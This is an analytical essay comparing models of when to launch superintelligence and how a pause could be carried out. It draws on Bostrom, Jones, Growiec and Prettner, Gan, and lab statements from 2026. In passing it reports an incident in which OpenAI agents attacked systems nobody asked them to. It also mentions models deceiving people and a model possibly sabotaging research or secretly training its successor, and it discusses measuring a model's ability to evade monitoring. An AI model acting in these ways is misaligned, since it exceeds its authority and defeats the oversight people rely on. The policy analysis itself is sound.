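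Habryka agreed that governments care less about future people than present ones, and said that he might too. But he pointed out that this is very different from not caring about them at all. He is right. Even a modest concern for future people favours waiting longer, so governments' preference for the living doesn't justify leaving everyone else out. Bostrom's idea of a moral parliament also supports this, because the impersonal view would have delegates too, and they would bargain for a later launch.

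### What living people want

Jan Kulveit's objection applies even if only living people count. He argued that a count of quality-adjusted years leaves out other things people want, such as for their children to have happy lives, for the world not to end, and perhaps to live in a world they understand. Extinction would defeat an aim of any living person who wants humanity to survive, so a person-affecting view that gives weight to people's aims has to count that loss.

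Bostrom had written in the paper that he expected the effects of concern for family roughly to cancel out, since a grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake and they might accept an earlier one for hers. He told Kulveit that AI could help people who want to understand the world by giving better explanations, and that most technology is already a black box to most people.

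The cancelling works only for relatives who are alive at the same time. Haggstrom points out that this part of the analysis gives no weight to people's concern for future generations. Unborn great-grandchildren can't prefer an earlier launch for the sake of the living, so concern for them favours only safety. Kulveit's objection is harder to answer than Habryka's because it doesn't depend on rejecting the person-affecting view. The existing people Bostrom's paper is about want humanity to survive, but he left that wish for a later analysis of existential risk.

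### The case for putting the living first

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, welcomed Bostrom's paper and said he would go further. He argued that a pause would gravely harm billions of living people, including LessWrong readers and their parents, by delaying medical progress. He objected mainly that the impersonal view makes the eight billion people now alive almost irrelevant, because it gives equal weight to more than 10²³ possible future people. Barnett called this a "ghastly moral stance" and said he would reject it even if he thought AI was more dangerous than he does.

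Another commenter objected that delaying a cure withholds a benefit but doesn't harm anyone. A cancer patient can sue a factory whose pollution made them ill, but not a scientist who retired a year before finding the cure. Barnett answered that a government that forces companies to stop is more like a gunman who keeps a surgeon from operating. The comparison would be fair if the operation endangered only the patient. But launching a superintelligence would endanger other people too, and it is much easier to defend stopping a surgeon whose operation would endanger everyone in the hospital.

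Barnett has a good reason to reject a calculation in which eight billion lives hardly matter, but people can reject it and still give future generations some weight. Putting the living first doesn't settle the date either. Another commenter pointed out that fast development could also hurt people now alive through mass unemployment, disrupted elections and concentrated power, and extinction would kill them. Barnett accepted that his case for speeding up depends largely on the risk being low.

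### What the public thinks

One commenter in the discussion of Bostrom's paper doubted that people care strongly about humanity's distant future, citing falling birth rates, the small place of future generations in politics, and carbon emissions that keep rising after decades of debate. This evidence is weak, because a couple who choose to have one child may still be horrified at the thought of no more children being born, and people who worry about the climate can't cut the world's emissions by themselves.

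The same commenter quoted a survey study by Schubert and colleagues, who found that people asked in the simplest way "do not find human extinction uniquely bad". The finding is about how extinction compares with a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, not whether people mind extinction. Most didn't think the step from losing 80% of people to losing everyone was the worst part, apparently because they were thinking of the immediate deaths. More did when the researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences, or told them that the future would otherwise be very good. People's answers therefore depend on whether they are thinking about the future, and a question about when to launch superintelligence could easily prompt them to.

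The public may also care less about very long lives than Bostrom's models assume. A commenter argued that if most people wanted to live for centuries, societies would give it some priority, but they tend to see it as a selfish wish of the super-rich. In a 2013 Pew Research Center survey, 56% of American adults said they would not choose medical treatments that slowed ageing and let them live to 120 or more. Some may have imagined decades of frailty, as Bostrom would suspect. Still, a model that counts 1,400 years of life as a benefit for most people should allow that many of them may not want it.

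### Should people have to agree?

Haggstrom thinks developers should get people's informed consent before building superintelligence, as he argued in his 2025 paper *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. He considers consent from a solid majority of the world's population a reasonable requirement for what he calls the most momentous action in human history. He doesn't ask for everyone's consent, because that would amount to a complete ban.

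Haggstrom expects some supporters of an early launch to reply that people are confused about what they really want, and would agree with Bostrom's analysis if they thought clearly. He calls this paternalism. He doesn't oppose all paternalism, but he opposes the kind that offers people very long lives in exchange for a 95% chance of killing everyone.

A majority vote would exclude future people. It could also impose the risk on everyone who voted against it, or impose a delay on dying patients who would gladly accept the risk. And people can give informed consent only if they know roughly what the risk is, which is difficult because experts disagree about it enormously.

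Still, a vote could give a very different date from Bostrom's average, even if everyone voted selfishly. About half the world's adults are in their early forties or younger. With a 20% starting risk and 10% progress, a 42-year-old who cares only about their own lifespan should want to wait about 12 years, assuming about 0.7% of people in their mid-fifties die each year. Most younger adults should want to wait longer. So a majority could reasonably vote to wait more than a decade in a case where the best wait in the basic model is eight months.

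## Do other models of the same trade-off agree?

Economists who have estimated the tolerable risk usually accept much less than Bostrom's 97%, and one pair puts the limit at 0.28%. They disagree with him mainly about what superintelligence would bring. Bostrom models the benefit mostly as longer life, while the economists model it mostly as faster growth, and people who already live fairly well have little reason to risk their lives for more money.

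### Trading extinction risk for growth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones imagines an AI that raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in each year it runs. Society can switch it off at any time and keep the gains. Jones looks for the stopping date that maximizes expected well-being, counting future generations as well as people now alive.

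He estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times average annual consumption there. Running the AI for another year carries a 1% chance of ending all future life and adds 10% to all future consumption. Another year is worth the risk as long as a year of life is worth less than ten years' consumption. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more years' consumption, so at some point they should stop running the AI.

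How long society should run the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value. Jones uses the same kind of formula that Bostrom applies to extra years of life, with a parameter *γ*. At *γ* = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and society should run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a 33% risk of extinction. At *γ* = 2, well-being has an upper limit, and society should stop after four and a half years, having become 57% richer and accepted a 4% risk. If the AI's yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should never switch it on at either value of *γ*.

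Jones's other model is closer to Bostrom's choice between launching now and never launching. Society faces the whole risk once, when it adopts the AI, and growth then rises from 2% to 10% a year. These are the highest risks worth taking:

| *γ* | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
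| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

At *γ* = 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk. Longer life makes much more difference, because extra years don't lose value the way extra money does. In the last column, the AI also cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and the limit on acceptable risk at *γ* = 3 rises from 1.9% to 26.5%. Jones explains that lower mortality is "in the same units" as extinction risk.

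A lower discount rate gives the distant future more weight. With infinite consumption and *γ* = 2, it cuts the limit from 7.1% to 3.1% if lives stay the same length, because extinction would destroy more of what people value. If the AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the limit from 30% to 91%.

Jones gives a simple example without discounting. If the same number of people are born every year and AI doubles how long they live, a utilitarian should accept up to a 50% risk of extinction. The limit is one minus the ratio of the old lifespan to the new one, the same formula that gives Bostrom's 97%.

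But Jones and Bostrom reach this formula by counting different people. Jones counts everyone who will ever live, and longer lives help in his example because the world ends up with twice as many people. If the world could hold only a fixed number, longer lives would mean fewer births, the total years lived would stay the same, and Jones's utilitarian would accept no risk for longer lives. Bostrom counts only people now alive, so for him longer lives are a gain whatever happens to the population.

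Jones also notes that it may be best to delay until the risk is lower, but his models don't include that option. Tom Houlden added pauses to Jones's analysis in a forum post, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*. After finding an error in the code in August 2025, he reported that a pause is best in some cases.

### From 0.28% to 97%

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) reaches a much lower limit. It compares a world that grows by 1.75% a year with one where AI takes over the main decisions and the economy grows by 30% a year. Growiec and Prettner think growth that fast requires a takeover, because human decision-makers would slow everything down. In their model, people enjoy the growth forever if the AI shares human aims, and all die at once if it doesn't.

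Growiec and Prettner ask what a benevolent planner would choose, counting the well-being of present and future people at a 3% discount rate. With *γ* at 1.5, the planner should accept the takeover only if the risk of extinction is below 0.28%. If extinction were certain but delayed, the planner should accept only if it were at least 196 years away.

Changing most of their inputs barely affects the first result. A discount rate of 1% gives a limit of 0.22%, and growth of 10% instead of 30% gives 0.18%. But the limit rises to 45% at *γ* = 1 and falls to about 0.001% at *γ* = 2.

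The limit is also low because they assume people are already very well off. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum needed to survive. In their formula, such people already have 99.5% of the most well-being that consumption could give them. A year of life is then worth about 430 years' consumption, compared with Jones's six. With Jones's value and everything else unchanged, the limit would be about 16%.

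Even 16% is far below 97%, and most of the remaining gap comes from longer life. The next table starts from Growiec and Prettner's baseline and brings in Bostrom's assumptions one at a time, keeping each change:

| Assumption | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|
| Growiec and Prettner's baseline | 0.28% |
| Only people now alive count, with 40 years left on average | 0.27% |
| Success raises their life expectancy to 1,400 years | 44% |
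| No discounting of later years | 97% |

Counting only existing people makes almost no difference by itself, because a 3% discount rate already gives the distant future little weight. It matters when combined with longer lives, which then count as a gain even if the population doesn't grow. The discount rate matters only if people could live for centuries. Without longer lives, dropping it would leave the limit at about 0.3%.

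Growiec and Prettner accept that AI would justify more risk if it reduced other dangers. They set this aside because they expect humanity to survive its other threats for thousands of years or more, and they think misaligned AI is far more dangerous than those threats. That comparison is reasonable if extinction is the only danger, but it leaves out the ordinary deaths that Bostrom hopes to prevent.

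Their case for spending more on safety doesn't depend on the 0.28% limit, because someone willing to take a large risk for a large benefit can still be willing to give up a lot to reduce that risk first. At *γ* = 1, the planner would accept a 45% risk if there were no alternative, but would still give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% risk. Jones took up the same question in a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025).

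### Does slowing down make people safer?

Jones, Growiec and Prettner treat life without advanced AI as safe from extinction, or at least as no more dangerous than life with it. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) points out that halting technological progress isn't safe if dangerous technology already exists. It separates risk that builds up with time from risk that comes with progress, much like Bostrom's cliff and bridge.

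Suppose existing weapons carry a 0.1% chance each year of destroying civilisation until some later invention removes the danger. The total risk is about 10% if the invention takes 100 years, but about 5% if faster growth brings it in 50. Growth may also help because richer societies are willing to give up more for safety. Risk could then rise at first and later fall, and faster growth would make the safer period start sooner.

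If risk comes from progress itself, with every new experiment having the same small chance of disaster, doing the experiments sooner leaves the total risk unchanged. Trammell and Aschenbrenner grant that going faster adds risk if the danger per year rises more than proportionally with the pace. For example, if doubling the pace makes each year four times as dangerous, the same progress takes half as long but carries twice the total risk.

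Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high. So even people who care only about humanity's survival can have a reason not to wait too long, as Binder's model also implies. But in the 2024 version of their paper, they draw this conclusion for acceleration that affects all sectors equally. A race that speeds up AI capabilities more than safety research would be a different case.

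### A speed limit that follows the evidence

A company may not want the launch date that is best for everyone, because it can keep much of the profit while others bear most of the harm. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) ask how to regulate such a company when it may know more than the regulator.

In their model, people can learn about a technology by scaling it up, which may cause harm they can't undo, or by waiting for new information, which means losing the benefits in the meantime. In each period, the regulator limits the scale to the level it would choose itself, given what it knows, and it updates the limit as new evidence arrives. The company can stay below the limit without a penalty but can't exceed it.

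Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this rule gives society the best possible guarantee in the worst case, whatever the company knows and however much it favours risk. The company is always at least as keen to expand as society is, so if it holds back, it probably has a reason that would also persuade the regulator. They also prove that this is the only rule with that guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later.

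The result doesn't give a launch date or a tolerable level of risk, since the regulator has to supply its own estimates. It fits Bostrom's finding that people should choose the date based on test results instead of fixing it in advance. But Koh and Sanguanmoo also extend their model to a case where waiting also gives people time to reduce the danger. There they assume that harms are at least as hard to fix at a larger scale, which favours slowing down early, whereas Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest once the full system exists.

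### Two promises and an unknown number

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, builds a model in which waiting is useful only if safety research works. A regulator promises to cap the monthly risk that people permanently lose control of AI. It also promises to delay no advance in capability by more than 12 months, so that a rival can't take the lead. The regulator has to set these rules before it knows how productive safety research is.

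A company divides its computing power, or compute, among customers, research into stronger models, and safety research. Safety research builds up knowledge, *S*, which protects against every later model. The monthly hazard is

*λ* = (*h* + *k* × speed) × *e*^(−*S*).

Here *h* is the danger of running the current model for a month, and *k* is the danger of each step to a stronger one. Both rise as AI becomes more capable. Slowing down reduces the danger from new steps each month, but the company still has to take those steps, and it spends more months running dangerous models. If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can therefore raise the total risk.

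Gan takes his main numbers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. His scenario begins with AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with AI that outperforms top experts at practically all intellectual work. At full speed this takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, with three quarters of that risk coming in the last three months. Gan assumes compute doubles every six months, with half going to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers.

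The forecasters also think that a system of outside risk assessments and government limits would reduce the risk to about 40%. Gan treats that system as a 12-month pause at the start and calculates how productive safety research would have to be to produce the reduction. Each month of research at the usual 5% share would have to remove 8.3% of all later hazard, a figure he calls the fitted productivity.

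The final model stays under the ceiling only if safety knowledge cuts the danger of running it by a factor of 57. At the fitted productivity, this takes at least 17.2 months with all compute devoted to safety. The deadline allows 30 months, the 18 at full speed plus 12 more. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the fitted value, no policy can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

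### Learn, then replay

Gan proposes a policy that can keep them if productivity is at least 69% of the fitted value. For the first 12 months, the company stops improving its AI and puts all its compute into safety research. It then follows the full-speed development path, exactly a year late. Compute has quadrupled in the meantime, so capability research needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest goes to safety.

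Customers get nothing until the final AI is ready in month 30. Gan also looks at cheaper versions:

| Policy | Productivity needed, relative to fitted value | Risk at fitted value | Services lost over five years | Over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months of learning, then all spare compute to safety | 69% | 2% | 13% | 100% |
| 12 months of learning, then 5% of compute to safety | 108% | 9% | 4.7% | 51% |
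| 7.5 months of learning, then 40% of compute to safety | 100% | 8% | 4.1% | 52% |

If productivity is only 69% of the fitted value, the policy in the first row leaves an 8% risk. Gan compares this with a 75% risk at full speed, but the 75% is for productivity at the full fitted value. At that value, the risk is 2% under the policy and 75% at full speed.

The loss of 13% over five years looks small because customers get far more value in the later years, when AI is better and compute is more plentiful. At full speed, the first five years of service are worth almost 14 times as much as the first two. The loss also depends on how quickly AI develops. If full-speed development took 36 months, customers would wait until month 48 and lose 43% of the five-year value. Gan doesn't combine these losses with the risk of catastrophe into a single measure of welfare, so he doesn't say which policy is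 best overall.

All these percentages rest on forecasters' judgments and Gan's own assumptions. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of losing control of AI. Gan cites other forecasters who put the risk of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. A lower starting risk doesn't change the productivity his policy needs, but only because he lowers the ceiling in the same proportion.

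### Early or late?

Gan's policy starts with a pause, while Bostrom recommends moving fast and pausing at the end. Gan tests the timing with a 12-month pause that moves capability compute into safety research. In his main scenario, pausing at once is best and cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. An immediate pause is still best if safety research becomes three times as productive as AI improves. Waiting helps noticeably only if half of the early knowledge also becomes useless for later models. The best pause then starts in month 9 and lowers the risk to 27%, compared with 30% for an immediate pause.

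These results conflict with Bostrom's less than they seem to. The scenario starts when AI can already automate software engineering, so an immediate pause would come late in what Bostrom calls Phase 1. Bostrom also assumes a bigger jump in the productivity of safety work than Gan tests. He has it go from removing 10% of the risk a year to removing 70%, which makes it about 11 times as fast.

Gan and Bostrom also differ on how dangerous it is to keep an advanced system while working on it. Just before the end of Gan's full-speed path, running the current model for a month would carry about a 45% risk of catastrophe if that level of danger lasted, so a pause this late does more harm than good. Bostrom assumes that researchers can keep the system confined. If they can, a late pause is much more attractive than Gan's scenario suggests.

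### Which inputs drive the disagreement

The models have different aims as well as different numbers:

| Model | Aim | Who counts | What AI brings | How risk enters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, launch now or never | Longest expected life | People now alive | Much longer life | Once, at launch | Launch if risk is below 97% |
| Jones, one-off risk | Most well-being | Present and future people | Growth, perhaps longer life | Once, at adoption | Limits of 2% to 35% with growth alone |
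| Growiec and Prettner | Most well-being | Present and future people | Growth | At takeover or later | Limit of 0.28% |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Consumption and survival | Present and future people | Growth and new ways to reduce risk | With time and with progress | Some growth is usually safer than none |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | Best worst-case guarantee | Society as a whole | Uncertain gains | As the technology scales up | A cap that follows the evidence |
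| Gan | Keep a risk ceiling and a deadline | Lives have no explicit weight | Better services | Each month and each advance | 8% risk for 13% of five-year services |

The choice between launching and never launching depends most on whether success would give existing people much longer lives. If it would, they can rationally accept a high risk even when extra money is worth little to them. If it would bring only growth, the choice depends on how much people would gain from being richer. Poor people value a year of life at fewer years of consumption than rich people do, so Jones expects them to accept more risk. Bostrom likewise concludes that poor people have more reason to want an early launch.

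Competition could change the risk itself. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that the risk depends on the technology and also on market structure, limited resources and institutions, which a model with a single decision-maker leaves out.

The speed of safety research matters most to the choice of when to launch, and Gan is much more optimistic about it than Bostrom. At Gan's fitted productivity, safety research removes about 64% of the later hazard in a year, even with only 5% of compute. Bostrom expects progress that fast only in the first few months after AGI. Bostrom's faster rate for the years before AGI, 10% a year, is about a tenth of Gan's fitted productivity. At 10% a year, no policy could keep both of Gan's promises.

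## Could a well-timed pause be carried out?

All these models assume that somebody can choose the launch date, or at least make rules that everyone follows. Bostrom concedes that nobody can simply set the date. Companies and governments want different dates, and none of them controls the rest. Aiming for the best date may require methods that could easily lead to a much worse one. He therefore says that his models don't imply any policy by themselves.

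He calls this a problem of the "second best", after an idea in economics. When the ideal arrangement can't be achieved, going part of the way towards it can be worse than not trying. Suppose it would be ideal for every developer to pause for a year. If only the careful ones pause, a careless one may launch first.

The models can still help people who have no control over when superintelligence is developed. Bostrom points out that export restrictions on chips, taxes on data centres and laws against layoffs would probably all slow AI a little, whatever their purpose. Anyone deciding whether to support such a law therefore has a reason to ask whether slower development would be better.

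### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. A pause might come too early, so that people see no benefit and are less willing to stop later, when stopping would help. If campaigners predict disaster and are ignored, and no disaster follows, people may ignore their next warning.

Recent history gives some evidence against the second worry. Campaigners called for a pause in 2023, developers carried on, and there was no catastrophe. Yet the think tank IFP reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. But the 2023 call didn't lead to a pause, and nobody has yet seen how people react to a pause that happens and seems pointless.

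Work could also continue in secret, or move to countries that care less about safety. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose numbers Gan used, replies in *How to pace the US frontier* that a slowdown in the United States would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. This would slow them only to the extent that they depend on American research.

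Another reply concerns cheating. *AI breakout time*, a proposal written shortly before the US-China summit of September 2026, takes its idea from the old nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb. If every developer stayed a year short of some dangerous capability, a cheater would need a year to reach it, and others might notice in time. But it is hard to judge whether a developer is a year away when AI is improving quickly.

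If a government exempts national security from a pause, AI work may move from companies to the military. Bostrom expects more destructive uses, less public oversight and perhaps less competent safety work. A small group might also find it easier to use AI to seize power. He thinks an international ban could avoid some of these problems if it covered all new frontier systems (the most capable ones) and included effective inspections.

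A short moratorium might also become permanent. Governments could keep extending it, and the apparatus enforcing it could push the world towards totalitarian rule. A commenter in the debate over *AI pause will likely backfire* replied that people made the same argument about controls on nuclear weapons, which have mostly worked without producing a world dictatorship. The comparison is a fair answer to the fear of tyranny, but it supports Bostrom's fear of permanence, because nuclear controls have lasted more than half a century with no end in sight.

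The last major danger is a sudden jump when the pause ends. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, developers can then train a much stronger system all at once, and society will have had no practice with the systems in between. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. At that rate, developers would have about six times as much computing power after a pause of 1.3 years and a million times as much after ten years, although a long ban would presumably discourage companies from buying chips.

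A rule can reduce this danger by controlling what happens after the pause as well as during it, instead of letting the pause simply expire. Under Gan's policy, for example, the company returns to its old pace of development and puts the extra computing power into safety research.

Bostrom also mentions recession, violence by radicalised campaigners, and a backlash in which AI companies push safety researchers aside. He grants that even a failed campaign could help, for instance by making increased funding for safety research look like a reasonable compromise. He calls the ways to backfire "many and quite plausible" but doesn't estimate how likely any of them is, so his list is a good reason to design a pause carefully but can't show that a pause would do more harm than good. Several items also apply mainly to long pauses, and the optimal pauses in his models are mostly short.

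### Who would do the pausing?

Bostrom considers three kinds of pause. In the first, a single developer ahead of its competitors when AGI becomes possible uses some of its lead to take extra precautions. He finds this relatively attractive because it needs no new law or enforcement agency and can't easily become permanent. The pause ends when a competitor catches up, unless the evidence of danger is strong enough that the competitor stops too.

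This kind of pause can last only as long as the lead. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in November 2026 that the leading US companies are usually only a few months apart, and that their lead over Chinese models is seldom longer than six to twelve months (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Gan reports that the AI Futures Project puts the leading country's lead at four to eight months, but thinks a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Catching up would presumably take longer than the current lead because the rival would no longer have new American work to copy.

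In Bostrom's models, the best late pause is often either 3.6 months or 1.3 years. A company with a few months' lead might manage the shorter one. The longer one exceeds the entire American lead over China, even by the higher estimate. A company would also have to be sure of its lead, which is hard because rivals don't announce what they have in development.

The second kind is a moratorium imposed by one government. It can last longer because it also stops the leading developer's domestic competitors. But it needs a law, inspectors and a way to decide when to end it, and it risks bureaucracy, military exemptions and permanence. Bostrom thinks it is less likely to last too long if officials introduce it for practical reasons than if a popular movement against AI forces it through. But officials may not act without such a movement.

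He also considers a law that allows developers to deploy AGI once it meets safety standards. This might be better than a ban in theory, but he doubts that anyone could write the standards precisely enough.

The third kind, an international agreement, is the only one that could last for many years without giving the lead to a country that didn't pause. It needs the cooperation of every country able to build advanced AI and a reliable way to detect violations. If enforcement is weak, development continues in the least cooperative countries, but strong enforcement leaves nowhere to develop AI, which makes the ban more likely to become permanent.

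Bostrom suggests a smaller deal if the United States and China are level in AI development. Both would suspend large training runs for a fixed time, and inspectors might check that their biggest AI centres were idle. IFP recommends that the two governments start preparing ways to verify such agreements now.

But idle data centres might not be enough. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, revealed in December that the company had trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10²⁶ operations each, including some that advanced the frontier. In *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports that people had often overestimated the figure. If developers can make important advances with fairly small training runs, inspectors who watch only the largest runs will miss some of those advances.

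### Four ways to slow the leading companies

The AI Futures Project has the most detailed proposals for what a US regulator could do. It suggests starting with the simplest and moving to harder ones later, but using only one of the two in the middle:

| Rule | How to check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause, with all computing power serving outside customers | Confirm that companies use none of it for training | Companies can stockpile training data, and staff can still make models more efficient |
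| At least 70% of computing power for outside customers and 25% for published safety research | Auditors work inside the companies | Most of the extra time comes while AI is still relatively weak |
| AI research may use only models that finished training at least nine months ago | Auditors decide what counts as AI research | The age of a model is only a rough guide to its danger |
| A limit on existential risk, such as 1% a month for each company | Outside experts with employee-level access estimate the risk | The estimates are subjective, and companies will press for low ones |

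The second rule requires companies to publish the safety research because auditors would struggle to tell it apart from work on stronger models. A company that used the computing power meant for safety to make its AI more capable would pay the whole cost and have to share the results with its competitors. The AI Futures Project would start with a small fraction of computing power, perhaps 5%, in case much of the work improved capabilities anyway.

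The third rule deals with AI that helps build its successor. The nine-month wait would slow development most if AI turned out to build its successors very quickly. It would also delay when a model could sabotage research or secretly train the next one to share its aims. The public would probably get to use each new model before its developer could use it for research.

The group prefers the fourth rule in the long run because it would let companies continue development when they had good evidence of safety. But 1% a month is an enormous risk for a regulator to allow. The group compares it with US aviation rules, which limit the chance of a catastrophic failure to one in a billion per hour of flight.

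The forecasters agree with Bostrom that time is most valuable late in the process, when the danger is greatest and researchers have smarter AI to help them, but they still want a pause to start soon. Eli Lifland, who writes for the group, called in December for a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China is determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing the race. He gives this plan in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026).

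Lifland and Bostrom disagree partly about how much time safety research needs. Lifland doesn't believe researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to make superintelligence safe, even with help from AI. He thinks the risk can become very small only after many years of slowdown, which would require an agreement with China. Researchers might achieve a great deal in a year if safety work goes as fast as Bostrom expects just after AGI, but if Lifland is right, a pause as short as America's lead can't make a launch safe.

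### Why Amodei changed his mind

Some developers now support slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argues that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He also recognizes that delay can do harm. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, a kind of loss that counts against waiting in Bostrom's models.

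Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. He writes that studying the AI of that period to learn about dangerous systems was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models can act on their own and deceive people, so researchers can learn from them directly. He believes one or two extra years of such work before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

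This is close to Bostrom's reason for pausing late, but it leads Amodei to slow down earlier. Bostrom expects the burst of safety progress once AGI exists, and recommends moving quickly until then. Amodei thinks companies' current models are good enough to learn from.

Two developments persuaded Amodei. Since about the summer of 2026, AI had been advancing much faster, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. And in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but he fears that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

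Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that democratic governments and companies agree on limits, and that the United States then seek wider agreement, including with China. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably. Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and points out that Amodei's company was ahead when he asked everyone to slow down. A leading company does stand to gain from rules that preserve its lead, so it matters who writes them.

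### What Anthropic has done so far

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might then build it first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. He proposes laws that would let government block dangerous training as well as releases. The laws would also make companies wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to improve its successors.

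Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of this wait as an experiment. It also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve alignment and protect the model from theft, and wasn't responding to a security incident. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close.

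Lifland's group estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Pretraining stops, but the rest of the research continues. He thinks the waiting period would do more if Anthropic kept it up. These are his median estimates for two milestones:

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI automates nearly all white-collar work |
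|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimates are very uncertain, and the second row assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Even so, the delay is much shorter than the year or two Amodei hopes for. The company is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, in addition to dozens who had already moved, according to *AI*, a newsletter post about the second essay (Parekh, 2026).

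These steps are all voluntary, and Amodei describes them as experiments rather than permanent commitments. Anthropic had promised to pause on its own in some circumstances, but it dropped its unilateral commitments in February 2026. The Center for AI Safety cited that decision in November when it organised a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Anthropic has since shown that it will accept some delay without being forced to. But other developers can't rely on it to keep doing so, and a company is most likely to break a promise to pause when it has a lot to lose by pausing.

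### How would anyone know when to pause?

A late pause needs a signal for when to start. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text before further training for particular jobs. Companies would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and would cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their AI well enough.

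Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied twelve days later. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he welcomes the idea and publishes Anthropic's loss figures, but argues that loss isn't enough because it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as coding and solving science problems.

*Anthropic の研究* (2026), on the Japanese site oaoage, gives some of his examples. Three versions of the Claude Sonnet model had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model, yet GPT-4.5 scored 137 and o3 scored 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

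Companies could also change the figure by adjusting how they train or test a model. And a limit on loss might encourage them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. He would combine several measures, including a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

Outsiders can't easily check the last of these. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied it with unusual access to Anthropic's internal data. METR's main finding, according to Scripps News in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), was that development was about twice as fast as a year earlier. In the published version, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most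 informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk. Much of the removed evidence was also ambiguous, so full publication might not have settled the matter.

Anthropic also publishes figures on the share of its AI research done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. It says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let outside evaluators monitor these figures. They would be a better basis for a pause than a company's private judgment, but only if competitors measured the same things in the same way.

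### How close is the late pause?

By Bostrom's definitions, the world still seems to be in Phase 1, the time before developers can deploy AGI. In his November essay, as quoted by Lifland, Amodei writes that AI can't yet build its own successors without human help but may be able to soon. METR finds that the abilities AI needs for such research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

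Developers could therefore miss the right moment for a late pause, and missing it matters more as AI development speeds up. If Anthropic is developing AI about twice as fast as a year ago, as Scripps News reports, starting a pause six months late now would allow about as much progress as starting one a year late would have then.

Public models show only part of what companies have. Anthropic's December charts include three models it hadn't released, from August, September and November. 凤凰网 reports that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. Outsiders who use released products to decide when to pause will therefore think they have more time than they do.

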